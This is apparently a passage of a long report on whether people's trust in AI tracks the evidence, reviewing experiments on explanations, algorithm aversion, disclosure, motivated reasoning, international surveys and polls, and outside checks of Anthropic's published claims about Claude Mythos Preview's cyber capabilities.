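The city could use this idea when it designs explanations for caseworkers. "The claim gives the rent as £640, but page 2 of the lease gives it as £460" lets a caseworker find the page and check the figures in less than a minute. To check "This claim resembles earlier claims that turned out to be false", she would have to find the earlier claims and decide whether the resemblance matters, but the explanation might still make her more confident in the score.

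The job applicant experiment shows that making a mistake easy to check doesn't always mean people will catch it. Participants had the CV in front of them, but the charts still drew them towards the wrong scores. They may not have compared the charts with the CV, or they may have started from the system's score and adjusted it too little. The caseworker with the lease has a better chance of catching a mistake, because she knows from the explanation where to look and what she should find there.

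### Judging first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its answer, for example by hiding its advice until they have made their own judgement. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment that tried three forms of this on people making decisions about healthy food. All three limited access to the AI's recommendations. They reduced overreliance, but people found them more demanding, which might put users off in everyday work.

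Danry and colleagues also describe a system that turned its explanations into questions. People who got the questions were better at recognising logically flawed statements than people who got no feedback or people who got ordinary explanations from an AI that was always right.

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice is not enough by itself to stop wrong advice from swaying them. The medical students, the people who rated headlines and the people who predicted strokes all judged first, and wrong advice still swayed many of them. Everyone in these experiments judged first, so the results can't show whether it helped. In the university dropout study, which compared the two approaches, people who answered first accepted wrong advice more often than people who didn't.

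Judging first may also make people too stubborn. In the Eurovision experiment, participants rarely gave up their first guess, and switched in only about 11% of the cases where switching would have corrected a mistake. Tests of cognitive forcing therefore need to count the good advice people reject as well as the bad advice they accept.

### From single answers to whole systems

All of these experiments are about single answers, while deployment reasoning is about whether to use a system at all, which probably makes it harder for an individual to judge. A medical student can compare an explanation with the patient's symptoms, but a member of the public who reads that the benefits tool wrongly delays 4% of honest claims has nothing to compare the figure with. Like the people who read that 86.36% of similar patients were at low risk, she may have a true figure that leaves out what she most needs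 to know.

It is also unclear how much explaining one answer affects trust in the system that gave it. Hunsicker and colleagues asked participants after each applicant how much they trusted "the algorithm", but acknowledge that some participants may have been thinking of the latest score and others of the whole system.

In other ways, deployment reasoning may be easier to test. Participants in these experiments worked alone and had little time for each answer. A published case for the benefits tool can stay online for years, which gives journalists and tenants' groups time to check it. Such experiments could therefore underestimate how much published reasons improve public judgement, if outsiders can get the data and their findings reach residents.

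## Does disclosing errors and limits correct trust or only lower it?

Publishing how often the city's benefits tool goes wrong may lower people's trust in it. Their trust becomes more accurate if they had expected too much of the tool, but not if they reject one that makes fewer errors than the caseworkers did. Experiments have found both responses. People often abandon a good algorithm after seeing it err, but they also rightly trust weak evidence less when told it is weak.

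### Abandoning the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with nearly 2,400 people. In the first, participants forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates, using information such as test scores and work experience. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the correct answers. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and learned how they had done, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

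The model beat people in all five experiments, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. Across the experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human forecasts saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments that allow this comparison.

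The participants in the first experiment rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Forecasts seen beforehand | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Own only | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model's only | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Participants were partly right to lose confidence in the model. Among people who saw both, the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average and their own by 27. Guessing the 50th percentile for every student would give an average error of about 25, so the model was only slightly better than a guess that ignored the applications. But participants barely lowered their confidence in themselves, although their own errors were larger, so they made a worse choice after learning something true about the model.

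This defence is weaker for another task, in which participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. The model's rankings were off by about 4 places out of 50, and people's by about 8. Seeing the model perform still lowered people's confidence in it and made them less likely to choose it. Pride in their own forecasts can't fully explain this, because the same thing happened when participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts.

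Reading a published error rate differs from watching errors one at a time. In an experiment closer to the first case, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*) told participants that a model for predicting students' maths scores was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Participants weren't told how far off a person would typically be, so they had nothing to compare the figure with. Because every participant received the figure, the experiment can't show how many would have chosen the model without it.

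Participants were much more willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts a little. In the first experiment, 76% chose it if they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% if they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. A second experiment with 816 people varied how much they could adjust the forecasts. In that experiment, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was only 2.

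People made more accurate forecasts as a result, because the model was better than they were. But an adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little about an average error of 17.5. As with the students whose comments couldn't change their workload, a small amount of control seems to have been enough for people to accept the model. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were also more likely to believe that it forecast better than they did. They were right, but being able to adjust the model was no evidence that it was better. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test a model that forecast worse than people did, which people might have accepted just as readily if they could adjust it.

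Other ways of reducing algorithm aversion have the same weakness. *Preventing algorithm aversion* found in five experiments with 1,167 participants that people used an algorithm more when it was labeled as learning. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) reviewed experiments on such methods and suggested telling people how many others found an algorithm useful. Either message could help people use a good tool, but a supplier could also attach it to a bad one.

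### Preferring the algorithm

People don't always start out hostile to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

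Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from people. A weight of 0.45 means that someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would change their guess to 152. Participants also gave more weight to algorithms when they forecast the popularity of songs and whether one person would find another attractive.

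The label made people more accurate here, because the advice was nearly perfect and they generally gave it too little weight. It didn't help them tell good advice from bad, since the advice was identical in both groups. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

These findings are compatible with algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 experiments, participants who hadn't seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a person. Many people seem to expect an algorithm to be good and then react strongly when they see it fail. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

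Later reviews find that aversion is modest on average and varies with the setting. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that they responded slightly less favourably to AI, with an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. The effect was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. Another review, reported by MIT Sloan (2025), covered 163 studies and found that people's choice depends on how capable they think the AI is and whether they think the task needs a personal touch. A shift towards AI could mean that people have noticed better systems or have become used to AI. Neither review's average shows whether people favour the better systems.

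Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) came closer to answering that question in *Not So Averse After All*. They argue that the usual experiments exaggerate aversion to algorithms by asking people to give up a forecast they have worked on. They instead gave participants with practical experience two ready-made forecasts, one from a person and the other from either a second person or an algorithm, to use in preparing a forecast for a superior. Participants showed very little aversion under these conditions.

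But participants were worse at noticing when an algorithm had performed well. They recognised a person's better record and used that person's forecasts accordingly, but they saw an algorithm as better only when its lead was much larger. Their stated trust in a forecast did not systematically depend on its source's record. If residents read the city's figures the same way, they could overlook that its tool makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers did.

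When people see an error can also affect how much they trust an AI. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each that an AI had classified for military security or social media moderation. For most participants, the AI made one mistake, either at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Trust depended on when the mistake came and how serious it was, not only on accuracy. People have good reason to care how serious a mistake is, but its position doesn't change the AI's accuracy, which is 13 out of 14 either way. The researchers warn that a designer could raise trust by making sure a sequence ends with correct classifications.

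### Warnings about an AI that checks skin lesions

In the forecasting experiments, people mostly learned about a model's failures by seeing them. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people about an AI's limits in advance would improve their judgement. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, participants saw the photograph, a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% who estimated accuracy best won £1.50.

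Everyone learned the AI's overall accuracy beforehand, but the rest of the introduction came in five versions. The table gives the average combined rating of trust and trustworthiness, as estimated by the researchers' model.

| Introduction | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two predictions the AI was confident about | 70 |
| Two predictions the AI was unsure about | 71 |
| One of each | 71 |
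| One of each, plus a warning about limits | 73 |

The warning explained that a small change to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion. This is a serious weakness in a tool that people might use with their own phones. Yet people who read the warning gave the highest ratings, about 6 points above those who saw no examples.

The warning itself may have done little. People in the last group also saw examples, so the fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples without the warning. Their ratings differed by only about 2 points, which was not statistically significant, even though a check confirmed that participants had noticed the warning. The higher ratings could therefore reflect the amount of information rather than its content, much as people seem to respond to the effort behind an explanation.

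After the task, participants completed a 30-question scale of trust in the AI system. The introductions made no reliable difference to their scores once the researchers accounted for factors such as their general readiness to trust AI. A study using only this scale would have missed the differences in the case ratings.

Ventura and colleagues then measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six measures of the AI's performance, such as the share of its predictions that were right. Between the introduction with the warning and the one without examples, calibration differed significantly on three of the six measures for the combined case ratings and on four for estimates of accuracy. The introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in the calibration of the case ratings, while the set of cases a person happened to see explained about 31%.

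The 31% is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the cases people see matter more than what they read beforehand, though the conclusion may be true. There were five sets of cases, and the AI did better on some than on others. Suppose it was right in 60% of one set and 80% of another, and everyone gave an average rating of 75 without noticing any difference. People would be 15 points off for the first set and 5 points off for the second, so the set would explain all the variation in calibration even though nobody had learned anything from it. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, so people probably noticed much less than the 31% suggests.

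The measure also leaves out discrimination between cases, so someone who gives every prediction the same rating can look well calibrated.

Ventura and colleagues also did not find that people became better calibrated over the 15 cases, although their statistical models for testing this gave unreliable results. Participants had little chance to improve because they never learned whether a prediction was correct. A claimant who receives letters from the city for years is in a similar position if nobody tells her which decisions were mistakes.

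### Admitting the use of AI

People who disclose using AI reveal something about themselves as well as about the tool. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI. Those disclosing included supervisors, professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds. Trust fell with different wordings of the disclosure, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. They attribute the drop to a loss of perceived legitimacy and found that it went beyond algorithm aversion.

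*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) summarises media studies with similar, though not uniform, results. Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) found a penalty for using AI in news tasks, and Morosoli and colleagues (2025) found a credibility penalty, but in advertising the effect was positive in some cases and negative in others. Participants in focus groups run by Cools and colleagues (2026) wanted fuller disclosure than a label when AI had done a substantial part of the work.

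Readers might be right to trust AI-assisted work less if it tends to be worse and they can't judge it themselves. To find out whether an admission makes readers' trust more accurate, researchers would have to vary the quality of the work as well as whether it includes an admission. An admission would help if it lowered trust only in the bad work, perhaps by prompting people to read more carefully.

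Schilke and Reimann offer only indirect evidence on this. When they combined their experiments, the penalty was smaller among people who thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. This suggests that doubts about quality account for part of it. Because they compared people with different opinions of AI, not work of different quality, their result doesn't show whether the penalty falls on the people who deserve it.

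The penalty also gives people a reason not to disclose. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person disclosed it. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20. Someone who cares only about being trusted would do better to say nothing unless the chance of exposure was above 50%. If careful workers disclose and careless ones don't, readers could trust the careless ones more.

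These experiments mostly test what happens when people disclose that they used AI. This disclosure is closer to the label in the claimant's letter than to the city's explanation of why it bought the tool, which could also include how well the tool works. The penalty is therefore evidence about bare labels, and it may overstate how much a fuller explanation would lower trust.

### Vaccines and weak evidence

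Researchers in health communication distinguish trust in a product from trust in whoever describes it, while studies of AI often combine the two. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a vaccine. Some were vague and reassuring, while others openly described its good or bad features.

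Openness about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. If the city admitted that its tool delays some honest claims, residents might therefore like the tool less but trust the council more.

Some fall in acceptance was reasonable, because a vaccine with more drawbacks is worse. The experiment can't show whether acceptance fell by the right amount. The gain in trust is also difficult to assess, because the experiment did not vary how honest the authorities were. Admitting a drawback is some evidence of honesty, but a dishonest authority could admit a small drawback while hiding a large one.

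*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which about 2,100 Americans saw a graphic on how well eye protection reduces the spread of the virus. Some read that the evidence was of high quality, some that it was of low quality, and others read nothing about its quality.

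People who read that the evidence was weak trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective. The effects were small (about a quarter of a standard deviation or less) but in the right direction. People who read that the evidence was strong responded much like those who read nothing about its strength, who seem to have assumed that evidence is good unless someone says otherwise.

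This is better evidence that disclosure can correct trust than a simple fall in trust would be, because people responded differently to strong and weak evidence. It also shows that a deployer can gain by omitting information. If residents make the same assumption about the city's register entry, a trial on 40 claims will impress them as much as one on 40,000 when the entry omits the number.

### John's argument against openness

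In *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John argues that openness can destroy trust that experts deserve. Most people can't check scientists' claims, so they trust scientists who seem to work the way they think good scientists should. But they may have the wrong idea of good science, believing, for instance, that good scientists never disagree about methods or let values influence their decisions. If scientists show how they really work, these people will see normal practice as misconduct and stop believing well-supported claims.

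The emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009 fit this pattern. Critics treated informal remarks about handling data as proof of fraud, but later inquiries found no fabrication. People who lost trust in climate science because of the emails drew a false conclusion from true facts about how the researchers talked to each other.

Among the studies of algorithms, the forecasting experiments best support John's argument. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 proposal that people expect algorithms to err but think humans are capable of perfection. Someone who believes this will see an algorithm's ordinary forecasting error as a reason to go back to a human forecaster, even though the human will make larger errors. The AI-disclosure penalty might work similarly if people think proper work is done without AI. But John's argument concerns trust that was well placed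 before the disclosure, and the penalty studies don't establish that people's trust was well placed.

The experiments on vaccines and eye protection fit the argument less well. People have good reason to think less of a vaccine with bad features and to be doubtful when evidence is weak, so they could have responded as they did without a false idea of science. People also didn't turn against the melanoma tool when they learned how easily a blurred photograph could make it give a wrong result.

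John's argument therefore applies best when a fact looks like a defect but is normal in good work. For example, the city's tool delays 4% of honest claims, which may look like a defect to a resident who assumes that caseworkers make no mistakes. If the city had never tested the tool on people who move often, that would be a real defect, and residents would be right to trust the tool less when they found out.

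To correct the false idea, the city could publish the tool's 4% error rate next to the caseworkers' 6% instead of hiding it. This might not be enough, since people in the forecasting experiments abandoned the model even after seeing it forecast better than they did. But they saw the errors one at a time, and a comparison of the two rates might be harder to overlook.

Whether people judge trustworthiness more accurately under secrecy or openness depends on how many experts or deployers deserve trust. Suppose people trust every deployer under secrecy. Under openness, they trust only 60% of the sound deployers, because normal practice shocks them, and 10% of the unsound ones. If 90 of 100 deployers are sound, people judge 90 correctly under secrecy and 63 under openness. If 70 are sound, the figures are 70 and 69. If 50 are sound, they are 50 and 75. John's case is therefore much stronger for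 a profession with a good record than for a group of deployers whose record nobody has checked.

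## Does public opinion about AI follow the evidence?

Few residents are likely to read a city's register entry in full. Most people form their opinions of AI from the news, from using it and from what politicians say about it. These opinions follow the evidence only if new information changes them and brings them closer to the truth. In a large experiment, Americans changed their views on government AI after reading about it, but they did so whichever side of the case they read. Surveys suggest that people's expectations also depend on how they already feel about AI and their government.

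### Personal experience and new information

In February 2023, researchers began a field experiment with American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They first asked how much the workers supported using a predictive algorithm instead of an official for decisions such as where to send police patrols, who gets food stamps and which defendants get parole. Then they invited 2,375 of them to do more paid work. One job paid $3 for rating comments and supposedly suited competent people who could see the bigger picture. The other paid $1 for cataloguing texts.

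Three days later, the researchers told the workers which job they had and whether an algorithm or a member of staff had chosen them for it. In fact, the researchers had assigned both the job and the supposed decision-maker at random, and everyone did the same work, reading eight comments by experts and rating the tone of each. Some workers read about the benefits of AI, such as that it might judge more consistently than tired or emotional people. Others read about its risks, such as racial discrimination, and the rest read about fashion. Seven of the eight comments had the same tone, and one had the opposite.

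Four to seven days after the job, 1,502 of the workers completed a third survey, which seemed to come from a different employer. They gave their views on government AI again.

Having an algorithm for a boss made no measurable difference to these views, whether or not the worker had got the better job. The estimated effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on the researchers' standardised index of support, and none was statistically significant. Most workers with an algorithm for a boss had noticed, since 73% of them remembered it correctly. Workers with an algorithm were also less satisfied and put in less effort than those with a human boss.

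Reading about AI did change people's views. Favourable comments raised support by about 0.044 points on the same index. One question was about using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Workers who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support this than those who read about fashion, and those who read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. This was one of the larger changes, while views on parole and restraining orders hardly changed.

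Workers also responded to information that went against their earlier views. Those who were initially sceptical became more favourable after reading about AI's benefits, and those who were initially favourable became less so after reading about its risks. The comments had no effect on support for unrelated policies, such as background checks on gun buyers, so a general change in mood does not explain the shift.

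The workers had good reason not to generalise from their own experience. The assignment was random, so losing the better job gave them no evidence about how well algorithms choose, let alone about food stamps. In the skin-lesion study, the cases people saw seemed to matter more than what they had read beforehand, but those people were judging the same AI they were watching.

Trust has to respond to information to stay calibrated, because a good tool can get worse, but responding isn't enough. The groups in this experiment began with similar views on average and moved in opposite directions, depending on which comments the researchers gave them. At most one group can have moved closer to the right level of support, whatever that level was.

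Suppose cities with good building enforcement tools publish favourable comments, and cities with bad ones publish unfavourable comments. If residents respond as the workers did, support will be 20 points higher for the good tools. If all the cities publish favourable comments, support will rise by 12 points for good and bad tools alike, and residents will be no better at telling them apart.

Nobody told the workers that the researchers had selected the comments for their tone, so they weren't being careless. They also picked sensible points as the most persuasive. Among those who read favourable comments, 26% named AI's accuracy, which is a good reason to use a system if the claim is true. But their only evidence was an expert's statement, and they had no test results for any of the systems they were asked about.

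### Motivated reasoning about performance figures

Motivated reasoning means interpreting information in a way that protects what one already believes. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) tested for it in Germany by giving people figures that had one correct interpretation. In one experiment, 1,692 people saw how many residents were satisfied with the handling of their parking permits. The table shows one version of the figures. Participants did not see the last column.

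| Who handled the permits | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 | 83% |

Participants first answered questions about their feelings towards AI. They then saw figures on how many people were satisfied with permit handling by clerks and by an AI. In one version, more people were satisfied with the clerks, but only because the clerks had handled more permits; the AI had the higher satisfaction rate. In another version, the researchers swapped the numbers so that the clerks did better. A comparison group saw the same figures labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B".

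Those feelings did not affect how people read the neutral tables. When the tables compared AI with clerks, people were about 20 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to choose the right answer if it strongly matched their feelings, and more than 20 points less likely if it strongly conflicted with them.

A rough calculation shows how much damage this could do. Suppose that people with neutral feelings are right 52% of the time, the average in this experiment, and that strong feelings raise or lower the chance of saying the AI did better by 20 points. An enthusiast would say the AI did better in 72% of the cases where it had and 68% of the cases where it hadn't. For a strong sceptic, the rates would be 32% and 28%. Both could barely tell a good system from a bad one (d′ is about 0.1), yet given identical figures, the enthusiast would be 40 points more likely to say the AI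 did better.

The task was hard, though, and people would have got 50% by guessing between the two possible answers. Some may have relied on their feelings because they couldn't work out the answer, rather than because they were resisting it. In a second study of 2,464 people, participants did better, with 66% right about the safety of self-driving cars and 61% right about predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend. Feelings still affected people's answers in both cases, but for the predictions they made people worse at reading unwelcome figures without making them significantly better at reading welcome ones.

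Hemesath and Tepe also consider a more charitable explanation, that people may treat the figures as one piece of evidence from a source they don't fully trust and combine them with their prior beliefs. That would be a sensible way to decide whether AI is generally better than clerks, though a poor way to answer a question about what the table shows. But participants had to say who they thought performed better "based on this information", and some may have taken this as a question about AI in general. The researchers suggest varying who produced the figures, for instance an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank.

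The German and American results are compatible. The Mechanical Turk workers read comments that were plainly for or against AI, while the Germans had to calculate which side the figures favoured. Prior feelings may have more influence when evidence is harder to interpret. The city could therefore publish the percentages instead of leaving residents to work them out, though none of these experiments tested whether that would help.

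### Expectations of government AI

In 2025, people across the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six good outcomes with AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts a rating of 6 or more as confident.

| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
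| Services better tailored to people's needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

On average, 35% of people were not confident of any of these outcomes, and 22% were confident of five or six. The first group includes people who chose the midpoint or "don't know" for every question, so not everyone in it was pessimistic. Together, those two answers made up as much as a quarter of the responses to individual questions.

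People therefore distinguish between what AI might do for them and how well the government will control it. In an earlier OECD survey, 44% were confident that governments would use AI to assess benefit claims only when this was safe and trustworthy. Neither result can show whether people are right, because the questions were about what governments might do in future and the OECD had no measure of how well each government's AI works.

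People who trust their government more also tend to expect more from its AI. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found a similar pattern in the UK and Japan, where trust in government predicted support for administrative AI more strongly than trust in other people did. Support fell in both countries when AI handled complex decisions instead of routine ones. It is sensible to distinguish between these tasks, but this doesn't show that people can tell good systems from bad ones doing the same task.

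The pattern doesn't hold between countries. Those with high trust in government are not necessarily more optimistic about its use of AI. Norway, for example, is known for high trust, but it is one of several countries where more than 40% of people have low confidence in government AI.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose 60% of people in one country trust their government. They expect three good outcomes from AI on average, while everyone else expects one. In a second country, only 30% trust the government, and they expect 3.6 good outcomes on average, while everyone else expects 1.6. In each country, people who trust the government expect two more good outcomes than people who don't, but the national average is 2.2 in both.

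This makes it doubtful that optimism about AI rests mainly on a government's record. People in the same country have the same national government, so its quality can't explain why some of them expect more from AI than others, although it may have treated some groups worse. If people trusted governments for governing well, and expected them to handle AI well too, countries with more trust should also be more optimistic about AI. It seems more likely that individuals apply their general attitude towards government to a new technology.

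Other explanations are possible. People who already get good services may expect AI to add little. A country can also be well governed and still use AI badly, in which case low expectations would be accurate. Testing whether they are accurate would require comparing each country's expectations with how well its AI systems perform.

The OECD also looked at which opinions went with optimism after accounting for age, education and other characteristics. People who thought their government would regulate new technologies well were confident of 0.75 more of the six outcomes. This was the strongest link with any opinion about how the country is governed, which makes sense because regulation could prevent some bad uses of AI. But people who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were also confident of 0.39 more outcomes. Cutting emissions and managing AI may both require governments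 to plan ahead, as the OECD suggests, but success with emissions is very indirect evidence that a benefits tool works.

People who said they knew more about AI were also more optimistic about it. Those who said they could explain AI to others were confident of 0.74 more outcomes, on average, than those who didn't know what it was. The survey relied on self-reported knowledge, and it can't show whether the greater optimism was more accurate.

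### Trust and the quality of government

Researchers have better measures of how well countries are governed than of how well they use AI. Norris compared the governance measures with people's trust in parliament, government, political parties and the civil service, using surveys from 2017 to 2021. She divided the countries into open and closed societies by how freely people could speak and get information from independent sources. The table shows how closely average trust followed each measure, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

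| Measure of quality | 43 open societies | 35 closed societies |
|---|---|---|
| Control of corruption | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Government effectiveness | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Rule of law | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Six World Bank measures combined | 0.56 | −0.15 |
| Liberal democracy | 0.37 | −0.64 |

In open societies, people trusted their institutions more where those institutions were better, and the combined World Bank measure accounted for about 31% of the differences in trust between countries. In closed societies, trust had no clear relationship with most of the measures, but it was highest in the least democratic countries.

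Norris offers three explanations for the results in the closed societies. People there may prefer strong leaders who promise order and growth. They may hide their real views from interviewers. Or they may believe propaganda because they rarely hear criticism, which would make their trust credulous in her typology. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In repressive countries, researchers often find less support for leaders when they ask people how many statements on a list they agree with, without asking which ones, than when they ask about leaders directly.

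She also found that people in open and closed societies look for similar qualities in a government. In ten closed societies, people trusted their government more if they thought it was competent, wanted to serve the country and was free of corruption. People in closed societies may therefore misjudge their government because they lack accurate information rather than because they apply unusual standards.

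The measures of quality come mostly from experts, whose ratings may partly reflect a country's wealth or reputation. Experts may also share citizens' mistakes if both rely on the same news reports. Liberal democracy is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a government can be undemocratic and still run its services well. Singapore, which Norris classes as a closed society, has an effective civil service and little corruption.

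Even perfect ratings wouldn't show that individuals judge their governments well. Prosperity could make people more trusting and also help governments work better, which these simple correlations don't account for. A country's average also hides disagreement among its people, and some of those who trust their government may do so out of habit, as their parents did. Most people live under only one national government at a time and never have to compare it with another.

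Norris's results by level of education raise further doubts. In the 31 open societies with more education, the correlation between trust and the combined World Bank measure was 0.78. In the nine with less education, it was −0.95, so trust tended to be higher where government was worse. This could mean people need education to use the information available to them. But nine countries is a small sample, and the groups in this analysis add up to 40 open and 36 closed societies, not the 43 and 35 in the main analysis.

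The match between trust and the quality of government in open societies is still useful. If bad governments are less trusted on average, they have a reason to improve, even if many citizens trust or distrust them for poor reasons. Journalists and opposition parties may also do much of the checking for everyone else.

### Polls on AI and its makers

Recent American polls mostly measure how much people trust AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys, and all found more negative than positive views of AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, concern outweighed excitement by only about two to one.

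The wording of a question affects the size of the gap. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), which is not among the five surveys, found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Some of this change may be due to chance differences between samples.

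Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while the figure was 3% in Pew's random sample.

Party loyalty seems to affect opinions of AI too. The Mechanical Turk researchers found no difference between Democrats and Republicans on government AI in 2023, and warned that people might become less open to information if the parties took sides. Democrats have since become more likely than Republicans to be mainly concerned about AI in general. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) describes Pew surveys in which Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2021 and 2023, but the two parties were level in 2025. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned.

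Supporters of both parties are judging the same technology, so evidence about AI alone can't easily explain this reversal. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have also become more sceptical than Republicans that the US government can regulate AI effectively. That change could be partly reasonable, since who is in office affects how well a government regulates.

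Trust in AI companies is also low. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters don't trust the leaders of these companies to decide in society's best interests. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), an article on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, reports that nearly three in four Americans think technology firms are not doing enough to prevent harm. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes surveys in the US and Europe in which people trusted AI's makers even less than they trusted AI.

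This distrust may be justified, but these results can't show whether people distrust careless companies more than careful ones. A more useful poll would cover named companies, so that researchers could compare trust in each company with how accurate outsiders had found its published claims to be.

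## What have deployers disclosed, and how did it hold up when checked?

Outsiders have checked some of the claims AI companies publish to justify their decisions. In two cases involving Anthropic, they mostly agreed with the company's conclusion but found some of its evidence weak. People who read only Anthropic's account would have judged the danger roughly correctly, but some of their reasons for that judgment would have been wrong.

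### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the general public because of its hacking ability. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, only a few major technology companies got access, and they used the model to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* repeats the claim that the model had found and exploited zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers didn't know about) in every major operating system and web browser.

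Most people couldn't test the claims about Mythos because they couldn't use the model. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who made this complaint and suspected the claims were overhyped. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, said he was "50/50" on whether they had been, after critics called his earlier video about the model too alarmist.

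The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did get to test the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports some improvement over earlier models in exercises that involve retrieving hidden data, and a larger one in simulated attacks with many steps. But AISI couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

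In June, Epoch AI published a broader check, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reviewed the public evidence. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both spotting flaws and working out how to exploit them. An attacker needs both skills, but Epoch AI judged them separately and reached a different conclusion about each.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 standard tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend in AI models since early 2025. The model scored about as well as the trend predicted for a model released seven months later (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

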